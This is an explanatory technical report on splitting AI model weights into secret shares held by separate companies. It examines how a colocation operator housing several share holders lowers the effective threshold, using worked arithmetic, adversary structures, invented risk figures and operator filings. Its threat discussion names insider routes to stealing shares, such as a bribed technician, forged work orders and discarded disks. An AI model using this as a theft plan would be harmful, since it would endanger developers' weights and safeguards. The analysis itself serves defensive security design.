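# Colocation operators and remote-hands staff: physical access to many tenants' servers and the separation of split model weights

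## How shared data centers work and why split model weights depend on them

In colocation, a company installs its own servers in a data center run by another company, called the colocation operator. The companies that rent space there are the operator's tenants. The operator supplies floor space, electricity, cooling, guards and cabling, and each tenant manages its own machines. Banks, telephone carriers, cloud companies and companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models all rent space this way, often in the same buildings.

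Colocation matters to one proposal for protecting AI models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under the proposal, a developer splits the weights into pieces called weight shares and gives each to a different company, so that no single company can read the model. These companies, called share holders, run the model together without joining their shares. The protection fails if anyone collects enough of the shares.

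### What a tenant rents

The smallest space a tenant can rent is usually a cabinet, a lockable metal enclosure that holds a stack of servers. A tenant with one cabinet shares a room with other tenants. Equinix, which operates 280 data centers in 36 countries, says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that its cabinets typically stand in a locked area shared by several tenants.

A cage is a locked mesh enclosure around one tenant's cabinets inside a shared room. The mesh lets cooling air through. Most cages at Equinix have steel walls with a two-inch mesh and wire 0.15 inches thick, though some have hard walls, according to the company's product page *Private Cage with kVA-Based Power*. Inflect, an online marketplace for data center space, defines a private suite in its guide *Cabinet, Cage, or Private Suite?* (2025) as a completely walled-off room for one tenant.

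Tenants depend on the operator's staff to very different degrees. Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*, a profile of another large operator, describes both ends of the range. A firm may rent a single cabinet and rely on the operator for everything around it, while a cloud company may rent a "cold shell", an entire bare building with a power connection. Digital Realty has moved away from cold shells in recent years and now mostly sells fuller service, so the operator does more of the work.

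Long contracts make it hard for tenants to move. Equinix's *Hyperscale vs. Colocation* (2020) gives terms of one to three years for small contracts and 5 to 20 years for large ones. A share holder that discovers another share holder in the same data center may therefore have to stay there for some time.

Two services bring the operator's staff closer to tenants' machines. Remote hands is paid work that the operator's technicians do on a tenant's equipment at the tenant's request, such as installing a server or tracing a fault. A cross-connect is a cable that the operator installs inside the facility to link a tenant to another tenant or to a network carrier.

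The operator may itself rent the building from a landlord. Equinix leases some of its data centers, and its annual report lists failure to renew those leases as a business risk.

### The companies between a model and its building

A model developer may never deal with the operator, because a cloud company is often between them. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. They own many data centers and rent others, and Equinix runs a separate line of buildings for them. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

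Suppose a developer rents chips from a neocloud, which keeps them in a hall rented from an operator. The developer's engineers log in over the network and control the model. The neocloud owns the machines and controls the software underneath the developer's programs. The operator has no account on any of these machines, but its staff control the doors, the power and the cables, and they can walk up to the hardware. In other cases one company fills several of these roles. Google develops models, sells cloud services and owns data centers, so much of its work involves no outside operator.

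According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tighter control, while serving a finished model to users spreads over rented chips and shared data centers in many places. The developer may not know who else is in those data centers. Shah and Feldman write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that data center landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

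### Splitting a weight into shares

A model's weights are a valuable product, and they also contain many of its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary who stole the weights could strip out those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a machine has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Computing directly on encrypted numbers is possible but very slow. A single pass through a model with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, takes several minutes, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025).

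Secret sharing keeps the weights hidden during use with less overhead. For example, a developer can split a weight of 37 into two shares using arithmetic modulo 100, which for positive numbers means keeping only the last two digits. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and gives it to the first share holder. The second gets 37 − 81 = −44, which is 56 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 137, and the last two digits are the original 37. Cryptographers call this additive secret sharing because the shares add up to the secret.

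Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight, however fast a computer its holder has. For the holder of 81, the weight would be 12 if the missing share were 31 and 0 if it were 19. Every possible weight fits exactly one value of the missing share, and the developer drew 81 without regard to the weight, so the holder has no reason to favor one weight over another. The same is true for the holder of 56.

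Real systems use larger numbers. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) work modulo 2^64 and turn fractions into whole numbers by multiplying them by 2^16, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. To split a whole model, the developer repeats the split for every weight, so each holder gets as many random-looking numbers as the model has weights. If the developer instead gave one company the first half of the model's layers and another company the rest, each could read its half.

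The threshold is the number of shares needed to recover the weights. Additive sharing always requires every share, so the threshold is two with the two holders here and would be five with five companies. Shamir's scheme, which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) covers for language models, allows a lower threshold. It hides the secret as the constant term of a polynomial and gives each holder one point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two points determine the secret, but with only one point it could still be any value. Three companies can then hold shares and the model survives the loss of one, but a thief also needs only two of the three.

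### Computing on shares

The holders can compute with the weight without joining their shares. Suppose the model must multiply it by an input of 2 that both holders know. The first computes 2 × 81 = 162 and keeps the last two digits, 62. The second computes 2 × 56 = 112 and keeps 12. The results add up to 74, which is 2 × 37, and neither holder has seen the 37. Additions work the same way. A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies weights by inputs and sums the products, so when the input is public, the two holders can compute most of the first layer without exchanging messages.

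The next layer is harder to compute because the first layer's output exists only as shares, so the companies have to multiply one secret by another. Suppose the 2 is also split, into 90 and 12. The product (81 + 56) × (90 + 12) has four terms, and two of them, 81 × 12 and 56 × 90, need a number from each company. The standard solution is a Beaver triple. A trusted dealer prepares two random numbers and their product, say 20, 7 and 40 (20 × 7 is 140, or 40 modulo 100), and gives each company a share of all three. The companies jointly reveal the difference between each secret and its random number, which gives 37 − 20 = 17 and 2 − 7 = 95 modulo 100. These differences reveal nothing about the secrets, because neither company knows the 20 or the 7. The product is then 40 + 17 × 7 + 95 × 20 + 17 × 95 = 3,674, which is again 74 modulo 100, and each company can compute its own share of that sum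 alone.

Running a neural network also requires repeatedly checking whether numbers are negative. Modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 can stand for negatives, so −37 becomes 63. Someone who holds the share 81 can't tell the secret's sign from that share alone, because the partner might hold 56 (the secret is 37) or 82 (the secret is −37), so the two must exchange messages to determine it.

The messages make the method slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that such methods are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, and that the first test on a model with 7 billion weights, run across three parties, took about five minutes per token, or word fragment. Smaller models are much faster. Pentyala and colleagues' model, which predicts how drugs bind to proteins, took under 10 milliseconds per prediction, but their test treated the weights as public and hid only the drug.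 Much of the field also focuses on hiding the input. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs language models across two servers to keep the user's prompt private and treats the weights as public by default, although its method also works with secret weights. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) does hide the model from both servers, but that model is a decision tree, which is far simpler than a language model. Splitting the weights of a large model uses the same mathematics but adds more overhead.

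That price depends on distance. Pentyala and colleagues approximate the running time as

T ≈ T_comp + R·τ + S/BW

where T_comp is the time spent computing, R the number of rounds in which one machine waits for another, τ the network delay, S the amount of data and BW the bandwidth. A thousand rounds at 50 milliseconds each cost 50 seconds of waiting. Between machines two microseconds apart, they cost two thousandths of a second. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, connected two servers by a direct cable, rewrote a widely used secret-sharing program to suit, and made it about ten times faster. They recommend placing the parties close together, and one of their suggestions is a shared colocation building with cross-connects between the tenants. So the share holders have a good engineering reason to end up under one roof.

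Each holder's machine, wherever it is located, must have its share of the weights available while it runs, because a processor cannot multiply by a weight it does not have. A company that only stored its share could encrypt the disk, keep the key elsewhere and switch the machine off, but one that serves users around the clock has to keep the share, or its key, within reach of a running machine. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt memory and isolate a workload from the software that hosts it, reduces this exposure, but the chip still has to compute on the unencrypted share.

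### The non-collusion assumption

Everything above relies on the non-collusion assumption, which is that no single party obtains enough shares to recover the weights. This assumption can fail without any agreement between the holders, although Pentyala and colleagues define non-colluding servers as ones that "do not combine what they see". Someone who copies the 81 from one company and the 56 from the other can recover the 37, even if both companies are honest.

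Researchers usually defend the assumption by pointing to the holders' incentives. *P$^2$RAG* (2026), on private document search, repeats reasons Microsoft researchers gave in 2011: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into separate systems may be unable to coordinate. *Pura* (2025), on face recognition, argues that rival cloud companies would not collude because each would leave evidence in a competitor's hands. Li and Zhang name Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as a suitable pair. These are decent reasons to doubt that two large companies would conspire, but they apply much less to a third party that both companies let near their machines.

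Liu and colleagues argue that if both holders rent from the same cloud data center, one malicious employee there could see both memories and defeat the scheme. Putting the shares with two different cloud companies keeps that employee from seeing both, but the companies may still house their servers with the same colocation operator. Liu and colleagues call the operator's access a major drawback of their own colocation proposal, since the operator controls none of the tenants' software but can physically reach both parties' machines.

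Two competing companies that each hold a share of a model's split weights might rent space in the same data center, one in a cage and the other in a suite down the corridor. They have different owners, staff and software, and have never exchanged a password. But the same guards check both companies' visitors, the same technicians run both companies' cables, and one operator decides who can enter. Although the shares are nominally in separate places, it is unclear how far that operator, or someone acting through it, could reach both, and how much cages, escorts, audits and hardware protection would prevent that.

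## What one operator with access to two share holders does to a secret-sharing scheme

An operator that rents space to two share holders may be able to get both of their shares. If it does, it can recover whatever any other thief with two shares could. How much this weakens a scheme depends on which operators house the holders and how often access to a building leads to a copy of a share.

### From counting shares to counting operators

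Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) presents a threshold scheme as a way to protect cryptographic keys. A key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost to a single accident, and each spare copy gives a thief another target. Splitting the key into 2k − 1 pieces, any k of which recover it, helps with both problems, because the owner can still recover the key after losing k − 1 pieces, and a thief who steals only k − 1 pieces cannot recover it.

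Anyone with enough pieces can recover the secret, no matter how many people the pieces were given to. In Shamir's example, signing a company's checks takes three pieces. Each executive gets one piece, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. An operator that can reach three share holders' machines can also sign alone, although nobody decided to give it that power.

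In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer, cryptographers at ETH Zurich, gave a more general way to describe such situations. The designer lists the sets of parties that an attacker might corrupt together, called an adversary structure, instead of stating how many parties an attacker can corrupt. The attacker may corrupt any one set on the list, and every subset of a listed set is also on the list.

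Suppose companies A, B and C hold one share each, and any two shares recover the weights. The designer expects an attacker to get into at most one company, so the list of sets an attacker might compromise is {A}, {B}, {C}. But A and B both rent from operator X. If someone acting through X could copy both shares, the list must also include {A, B}. Those two shares are enough to recover the weights, so the scheme no longer protects against every case on the list.

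Desmedt, Wang and Burmester (2005), in *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, used a version of the idea that fits operators well, though they had computer viruses in mind. The ILOVEYOU virus spread only to Windows machines, so it made little sense to assume that machines in a network would be compromised independently. They gave every computer a color according to its operating system and let the attacker take all the computers of up to k colors, however many there were.

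If the color stands for the operator instead, security depends on the effective threshold, which is the smallest number of operators whose tenants together hold enough shares to recover the secret. In the example with A, B and C, the effective threshold is one, although the nominal threshold is two. When each company holds one share in one place, anyone who knows which companies each operator houses can find the effective threshold by adding up share holders, starting with the operator that houses the most, until the total reaches the nominal threshold. Suppose there are seven share holders, the nominal threshold is four, and the operators house three, two, one and one of them. The top two operators house five share holders, so a thief needs to compromise two operators instead of four companies.

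The count gets harder when a company keeps copies of its share in several places. If A runs the model in X's building and stores a backup of its share with operator Y, A counts as a tenant of both, because access to either copy is enough to obtain the share. A company that owns and staffs its own building counts as its own operator.

An operator that houses one share holder and the dealer that prepares Beaver triples may be able to recover the weights without the other holder, unless the dealer erases its triples as soon as it has sent them. In the earlier example, both companies see the difference of 17 and the dealer knows the 20 that masks the weight, so the dealer and either company could work out the weight together. Some protocols avoid this risk by having the holders generate the triples jointly, without a dealer.

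Designers of real systems usually treat separate companies as separate trust domains. *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that many academic papers assume servers in different trust domains, meaning under the control of different organizations, without explaining how to get them. Its own system spreads the shares over several cloud companies because each has its own data centers and administrators. In *Flock*'s analysis, if the application's provider set up the machines on every cloud, it would control them all, and the clouds would amount to a single trust domain. An operator with access to two share holders could undo the separation in a similar way. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-party design for the World ID iris database that assumes at most one party is dishonest. The design is meant for server farms with fast links, which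 adds to the pressure to put the parties in shared buildings.

### Repairing the scheme with a different split

A designer who knows about the shared operator can sometimes restore the protection by splitting the weights differently. Hirt and Maurer worked out when this is possible for unconditional security, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the attacker only reads the machines it reaches, a group of companies can compute any function on their shares exactly when no two sets in the adversary structure together include every company. If the attacker can also change what the machines do, the requirement is that no three sets together include every company. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer note in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* that the two-set condition is enough even then, provided the companies have a broadcast channel and accept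 a tiny probability of error.

Companies A, B and C fail the test because the sets {A, B} and {C} together include all three. No other split would therefore give these companies unconditional security against operator X and against C.

One fix is to require all three shares and accept less than unconditional security, or to bring in a dealer. Kaviani and colleagues' modules work this way and stay secure when an attacker controls all the parties but one. The attacker would then need to control C as well as X, which raises the effective threshold to two. However, an outage at any one of the three companies would stop the model.

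Adding a fourth company, D, with its own operator also works. The list becomes {A, B}, {C}, {D}, and no two of those sets together include all four companies. In *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, Hirt and Tschudi describe how to split a secret by making one piece for each set on the list and giving that piece to every company outside the set. To hide the weight 37 modulo 100, the developer could use the pieces 81, 20 and 36, which add up to 137. C and D both receive the 81, which keeps it from A and B. The 20 goes to A, B and D, and the 36 goes to A, B and C. Someone who raids operator X's building gets two copies of the 20 and the 36 but still learns nothing about the weight. For any two pieces, at least one company holds both, which lets the companies multiply secrets without a dealer.

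The method is old. Shamir opened his paper with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need one lock for every group of five, and the other six scientists get keys to it. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir invented his polynomial scheme to avoid such numbers. They also grow quickly in computing, where Hirt and Tschudi expect a list of about a million sets for 25 parties. Their best protocol sends an amount of data proportional to the length of the list, while the amount for its predecessor was proportional to the cube of the length. With four companies and three sets, the list is short enough to handle, and Hirt and Tschudi argue that these structures suit small groups better than a plain threshold does.

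Each set added to the list limits which other losses the scheme can tolerate. Five companies can ordinarily tolerate the loss of any two. Hirt (2001) explains in *Multi-party computation* that a design can tolerate the loss of a larger group if it stops protecting against the loss of certain smaller ones. If A, B and C share an operator, the five can guard against losing those three together, but then they can't also guard against losing D and E together, because the two groups include all five companies. A designer who doesn't know that A and B share an operator has no reason to put {A, B} on the list.

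### A calculation with invented probabilities

In an adversary structure, an attacker either can take A and B together or can't. Real access is a matter of degree, since someone who gets into a building may still fail to get a share out of a locked cage. A small calculation with invented probabilities shows how much that difference matters.

Two companies each hold one share of the weights, and an attacker needs both. Over a year, the attacker has probability p = 0.02 of getting into each company by a route that doesn't involve the building, such as an engineer's stolen password. The attacker has probability q = 0.01 of gaining control of a given operator, and then probability r of obtaining a given tenant's share. Apart from the shared operator, all these events are independent. Without any risk from operators, the chance of losing both shares would be p², or 0.04%.

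If the companies use two different operators, the attacker needs two separate successes, each through the company or through its operator:

P(two operators) = (p + qr(1 − p))²

If they share an operator and the attacker's success in one cage has no bearing on the other, the chance is

P(one operator, independent cages) = (1 − q)p² + q(p + r(1 − p))²

The first term covers the years in which the operator is sound, and the second the years in which it isn't. If success in one cage guarantees success in the other, the chance is

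P(one operator, linked cages) = p² + qr(1 − p²)

| | One operator | Two operators |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1.04% | 0.089% |
| r = 0.1, independent cages | 0.054% | 0.044% |
| r = 0.1, linked cages | 0.14% | 0.044% |

With r = 1, control of the operator always yields both shares, and sharing an operator makes the loss of the weights about twelve times as likely as using two. Nearly all of the 1.04% risk is q, so the two companies can do little to reduce it by improving their own security. Halving p lowers it only to 1.01%, while under two operators the same improvement cuts the risk from 0.089% to 0.040%. Adding a third company with its own operator, and requiring all three shares, helps much more, reducing the 1.04% to 0.031%.

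With r = 0.1 and independent cages, sharing an operator makes the joint risk only about a fifth higher than with two operators, because an attacker who controls the building still has to rob both cages, with a one-in-ten chance of success at each. The extra risk from sharing an operator is q(1 − q)r²(1 − p)², so cutting r by a factor of ten cuts the extra risk by a factor of a hundred.

In the linked case, the attacker still fails nine times in ten, but any success opens both cages, and the joint risk is more than three times that of two operators. The extra risk is now qr(1 − qr)(1 − p)², so making the cages ten times harder to rob reduces it only about tenfold. Whether the cages fail together therefore matters about as much as how often they fail. A master key could link them, as could a camera system that the same person can switch off, or a weakness in a server model that both companies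 use. Different hardware in the two cages would weaken the last of these links, whoever runs the building. The sections on operating rules, laboratory attacks and recorded incidents cover the evidence on the size of r.

### The same problem in reliability engineering

Engineers who build power plants and aircraft call this problem common-cause failure. A plant may have a second cooling pump as a backup, but if both pumps are in the same basement, one flood can stop them both. Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities then greatly underestimates the chance that both fail.

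A widely used correction, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that hit both. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance of losing both is roughly

P ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For the two companies under one operator with r = 1, Q is 0.0298 and β is about 0.34. In the linked case with r = 0.1, β is only about 0.05, but the shared cause still accounts for 0.10 of the 0.14 percentage points. Small values of β matter because the model multiplies β by Q but squares the probability of independent failure.

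The case of independent cages resembles another engineering tool, the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock strikes the whole system and each component then fails or survives independently. Engineers also include "lethal" shocks, which destroy every component, and setting r = 1 is equivalent to assuming that every shock is lethal. The choice between these models depends on whether the two cages fail independently once the attacker is inside.

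The analogy is limited because engineers estimate β from records of many similar components, and nobody has such records for stolen weight shares. Unlike a flood, a thief who wants both shares will also look for the operator that houses both companies. Garay, Johnson and colleagues model corruption as something the attacker pays for, with different parties requiring different resources. In that model, the attacker will go through X if bribing a technician there and getting into two cages costs less than breaking into A and B separately. The probability q therefore depends partly on the tenants' choices, since an operator becomes a more attractive target when a second share holder moves in. The calculation above holds q fixed, so it probably understates the risk of sharing an operator.

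### Who acts through the operator

Giving each operator a single q and r is also a simplification, because the people who might act through an operator have very different opportunities.

A lone technician is probably the easiest to recruit. A large operator employs many technicians, and a thief needs only one who is in debt or can be blackmailed, so q may be comparatively high. The value of r should be low, because the technician needs a reason to be in the cage, must get data out of a running machine without causing a fault the tenant would notice, and must then do the same in another company's cage. But a technician who has found a method that works on A's servers already has most of what they need for B's.

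Several employees are harder to recruit than one, because each person approached might report it to management. Once they cooperate, they can defeat controls that rely on one employee watching another. For example, a guard can approve a false visit while a colleague in the control room ignores the camera. Their cooperation raises r in both cages at once, so the linked formula fits a conspiracy better than the independent one.

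The company itself might also decide to take the shares. Its business depends on tenants' trust and many employees would have to know, so q is presumably very small. But management controls the locks, logs, cameras and maintenance schedule, and can take as long as it likes. The only remaining obstacles are protections the tenants installed and control themselves, such as their own cameras and hardware that encrypts the share in memory.

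An operator's honesty doesn't help against a legal order. A company that would never rob its tenants may have to open their cages for the police or an intelligence service, possibly under orders to keep it secret. Here q depends on the country and on who wants the model. Using two operators may not help, since one government can order both to comply if their buildings are in its territory. For this threat, the color in Desmedt and colleagues' model should stand for the jurisdiction, and a scheme with an effective threshold of three operators may have an effective threshold of one government. An order that lets officials remove a server doesn't necessarily give them its share, because they may be unable to read it if the disk is encrypted and the machine loses power on the way out.

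An outsider with stolen credentials may never enter the building. With an operator's account, the outsider could add a name to a visitor list or create a work order that honest technicians might then carry out. A single account with rights over the whole site would give access to both cages, so q depends on the operator's computer security and r on whether anyone checks the request with the tenant. If the outsider instead steals A's login to the operator's customer portal, the forged requests concern only A's machines. That risk belongs in p, and the outsider still has to find a way to B.

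### Refreshing the shares

The calculation so far assumes the attacker has a whole year to collect both shares. The shares never change, so one stolen in January still works in December. Shamir suggested changing them. The owner can choose a new polynomial with the same secret and hand out new shares, which can't be combined with the old ones.

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) develops a theory of defense against an attacker who moves between machines. The attacker controls a limited fraction of the machines at any moment but may visit all of them over time. The machines protect the secret by constantly replacing their shares. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) presents a practical version in which the holders refresh their shares at fixed intervals, such as every day or week.

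Suppose two companies hold 81 and 56, which add up to the weight, 37, modulo 100. To refresh the shares, the companies agree on a random number, say 30, which the first adds to its share and the second subtracts. The first share becomes 111, or 11 modulo 100, and the second becomes 26, so they still add up to 37. A thief who copied the 81 before the refresh and copies the 26 after it gets 7 modulo 100, which reveals nothing about the weight. A thief who was in the first company's machine during the refresh would know the 30 and could update the stolen share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a machine that the attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in both the period before it and the period after it. In their full protocol, every holder contributes a random polynomial with a constant term of zero, and each holder adds the values it receives to its share.

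Each refresh of a model with 7 billion weights, stored modulo 2^64, requires 56 gigabytes of random numbers. The companies could instead agree on a short key and generate the numbers from it, but they would then be relying on a cipher.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years, where a weekly refresh leaves an attacker only one week to collect enough shares. In the invented example, suppose each break-in is brief and equally likely in any week of the year. A weekly refresh then divides the risk under two operators by 52, from 0.089% to 0.0017%. Under one operator with r = 1, the risk stays at about 1% because the attacker takes both shares on the same visit. With the refresh, sharing an operator therefore makes the loss of the weights almost 600 times as likely, compared with twelve times without it.

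An operator's access to two shares counts as simultaneous if they can reach both between refreshes. If the shares are refreshed weekly, a technician who works in A's cage in March and B's in June gets nothing, but one who can visit both on the same night shift defeats the scheme. An hourly refresh might stop the second technician too, but it wouldn't stop someone who left a recording device in each cage.

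Refreshing also works only if the holders destroy their old shares. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, note that the protection is impossible on ordinary computers without erasure, and that secure erasure is hard to ensure in practice. Their own scheme avoids erasure but needs quantum computers. Forgotten backups are a particular danger in a shared building, because the same person may collect both companies' discarded disks. If the disks still contain the January shares, that person can combine the shares, even if one disk leaves in March and the other in June.

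Ostrovsky and Yung also assume that rebooting from read-only memory removes the intruder and that the devices connecting a machine to the outside world stay trustworthy. These assumptions are reasonable for a virus, but someone with physical access to the server could replace the memory chip or attach a device to the cable, and a reboot would not undo either change.

Herzberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any period, so that the others can rebuild damaged shares. A two-company split can't meet that condition once an attacker controls one company. The simple refresh above would still keep the weights secret from an intruder who only reads, but it couldn't replace a share that an intruder had destroyed. *Proactive Secret Sharing with a Dishonest Majority* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) addresses the case in which most of the holders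 are corrupt.

More recent schemes, such as the one by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), let the group of share holders change during a refresh. A could therefore pass its role to a company in another building without anyone reassembling the weights, but only if it found out that B rents from the same operator.

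## Company filings and market data on who rents from the same operators

A designer has to know which operator houses the servers that hold each share to find a scheme's effective threshold. Operators and their tenants disclose some of this in reports to investors. They write those reports to describe revenue and business risks, so the reports are better evidence that two companies pay the same operator than that their servers share a building.

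### Degrees of overlap

Two parties that hold shares of a model's weights and rent from the same operator may have their servers a few feet or an ocean apart, and the distance affects who could physically reach both servers.

| Where the two holders keep their machines | Who could reach both |
|---|---|
| Same room | A technician on one visit |
| Different rooms in one building | A technician or guard on one shift |
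| Different buildings on one campus | Staff who work across the campus, or someone who controls its access system |
| Same operator, different cities | The operator's management, several recruited employees, or an outsider with a company-wide account |
| Different operators | Someone who compromises both operators, or a government with authority over both |

The threats in each row also apply to the rows above it. For example, an operator's management can reach two cages in one room as easily as two buildings in different cities. Moving the holders further apart therefore removes the threat from a lone technician first and the threat from the government last.

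Distance also slows the computation, but not by much within one city. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to cross 20 kilometers of optical fiber, so a thousand rounds of messages between buildings on opposite sides of a city would add about a tenth of a second. That delay may be short enough to make using two operators in the same metropolitan area workable.

### Digital Realty's largest customers

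Digital Realty publishes a list of its 20 largest customers. At the end of 2025 they accounted for 50.9% of its recurring revenue, and the top three for 26.0%, according to its fourth-quarter figures. Digital Realty's *Financial Supplement* (2026) puts the top 20's share at 53.1% at the end of June 2026. The company names only half of the customers on the June list and describes the others in phrases such as "Global Cloud Provider". Ten of the 20 appear below, with the revenue per location calculated from the company's totals.

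| Customer | Locations | Revenue per year | Revenue per location | Average lease time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fortune 50 Software Company" | 75 | $550 million | $7.3 million | 8.4 years |
| Oracle | 42 | $509 million | $12.1 million | 10.8 years |
| "Global Cloud Provider" | 65 | $225 million | $3.5 million | 2.7 years |
| IBM | 33 | $106 million | $3.2 million | 2.4 years |
| Meta | 51 | $103 million | $2.0 million | 2.9 years |
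| Equinix | 14 | $98 million | $7.0 million | 2.9 years |
| "Leading AI Chip Maker" | 7 | $81 million | $11.6 million | 13.7 years |
| "Specialized Cloud Provider" | 5 | $67 million | $13.4 million | 3.3 years |
| Lumen | 109 | $59 million | $0.5 million | 2.9 years |
| Zayo | 112 | $48 million | $0.4 million | 0.8 years |

Oracle and IBM sell cloud computing, including for AI, and Meta trains its own models, so all three could plausibly hold a weight share. All three also rent from Digital Realty. If a developer gave each of them one share and they all kept their shares in that rented space, the nominal threshold might be three and the effective threshold one. They could also keep the shares elsewhere, since all three have other data centers.

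The first description on the list fits Microsoft, although Digital Realty doesn't confirm this. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, is listed separately in tenth place. If the first customer is Microsoft, two of the ten largest customers belong to one corporate group, and a designer would be wrong to count them as independent holders of weight shares even if they didn't rent from the same operator.

The chip maker wasn't among the top 20 tenants in December 2025, but six months later it had the longest average lease on the list. Over the same six months, Oracle's annual payments rose by 20% while its number of locations stayed at 42, so it seems to have expanded mostly by taking more space per site.

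### From a shared operator to a shared building

The customer list doesn't give the locations' addresses, but the number of locations suggests that some customers must share buildings. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies on the list (Oracle, IBM, Meta and four that Digital Realty doesn't name) had 355 locations between them, and Digital Realty managed 261 data centers. If a location means a data center, there were 94 more locations than buildings, so at least 16 data centers housed two or more of the seven companies, even if the overlap was concentrated in as few buildings as possible. If each company had picked its buildings at random, about 106 data centers would have housed two or more.

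Tenants don't choose data centers at random, which can make them more or less likely to share one. They cluster in the same few markets. Northern Virginia has 27% of Digital Realty's capacity, in 32 data centers, so two large customers are likely to both rent space there. But a customer that rents a whole building doesn't share it with other tenants.

The location counts aren't enough to show that any particular pair of companies shares a data center. Oracle had 42 locations and Meta had 49, and these could all have been in different data centers among the 261. If both companies had chosen at random, they would have shared about eight, but random choice is only an assumption.

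Companies can also share a building without both keeping AI hardware there. Cloud companies keep small amounts of network equipment in many places so that their customers can connect to them. If Oracle ran its AI chips in five large halls and kept a few cabinets of network equipment at the other 37 locations, it could share dozens of buildings with other cloud companies without having an AI server in any of them. Digital Realty's figures make it very likely that large technology companies share some of its buildings, but the figures don't identify any building where two named companies both run AI models.

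### Network sites and large AI leases

Companies rent at a network site to connect to the carriers, cloud companies and customers already there. Much of Equinix's business comes from such tenants. Equinix (2026) reported more than 4,500 deals in the last quarter of 2025 and over 500,000 interconnections, its term for links between customers, or an average of nearly 1,800 in each of its 280 data centers. New contracts in 2025 were worth $1.6 billion in annual revenue, according to Equinix's annual report. If the other quarters were as busy as the last, the average deal was worth about $90,000 a year. Tenants who sign contracts of that size mostly get cabinets, cages and connections, and they usually share rooms with other tenants.

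A large AI lease can be hundreds of times bigger. Digital Realty reported that its three data centers in Charlotte, North Carolina, had a combined capacity of 1.4 megawatts at the end of 2025. By June 2026 it had another 212 megawatts under construction nearby and had leased 94% of that, about two years before the expected completion date. Its construction figures don't show whether one tenant or several leased that capacity.

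Digital Realty gets 37% of its property income from sites it calls "network-dense" and 61% from sites it calls "campus". Its new business has shifted toward large leases. In the fourth quarter of 2025, leases of up to one megawatt made up $77 million of the $175 million in annual revenue it added (Digital Realty, 2026). In the next quarter, they made up $79 million of $423 million, because the company also signed its largest lease ever with a hyperscaler (Digital Realty, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it signed a record $855 million in annual rent, according to SmartArena's *Digital Realty v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil Core FFO na 2,10 USD* (2026), a Slovak news report.

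One megawatt powers only about eight cabinets of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at roughly 120 kilowatts each. A company that trains large models needs far more power and may well have a building to itself. A share holder that only serves a medium-sized model might fit into a cage at a network site, and the fast connections to other share holders would be a reason to rent there.

Judging from the customer list, many deployments seem to fall between these extremes. At Digital Realty's average rent of $169 per kilowatt per month, the $12.1 million a year that Oracle pays per location would buy about six megawatts, while the average Digital Realty data center has ten. An average Oracle location would therefore be much bigger than a cage but leave room for other tenants. This estimate is rough, because a few huge sites and many tiny ones could produce the same average. It may also be too low, since Digital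 Realty counts only its own share of the revenue from joint ventures.

A tenant with a whole building has no neighbors inside it, which rules out the first two rows of the table of overlaps but not the others. Two share holders could still each lease an entire building on the same campus from the same operator.

### CoreWeave as a tenant

According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave leases or licenses its existing data center space from other companies and does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities". Depending on the lease and the number of tenants, it may not control a building's generators or fuel tanks either. The company had 43 data centers with over 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, up from 10 with about 70 megawatts two years earlier. It has begun to develop its own sites, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

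This dependence could affect many AI developers at once. CoreWeave tells its shareholders that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud. CoreWeave would be an obvious candidate to hold a share of the split weights, and any scheme that included it would also depend on the companies that run its buildings.

In its report, CoreWeave lists many things that could go wrong at these sites, including physical break-ins and "malfeasance or interference, including by employees, former employees, or contractors". It doesn't specify whose employees, so the phrase could cover its own staff as well as the operators'. CoreWeave also warns that government agencies may bring legal challenges to get access to customer accounts.

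American public companies must disclose material risks, and their lawyers tend to list them broadly because an omission can lead to a lawsuit. The warning about malfeasance is therefore weak evidence that anyone at these sites has misbehaved or is likely to. CoreWeave's statement that it doesn't control the facilities deserves more weight because it describes how the company operates now.

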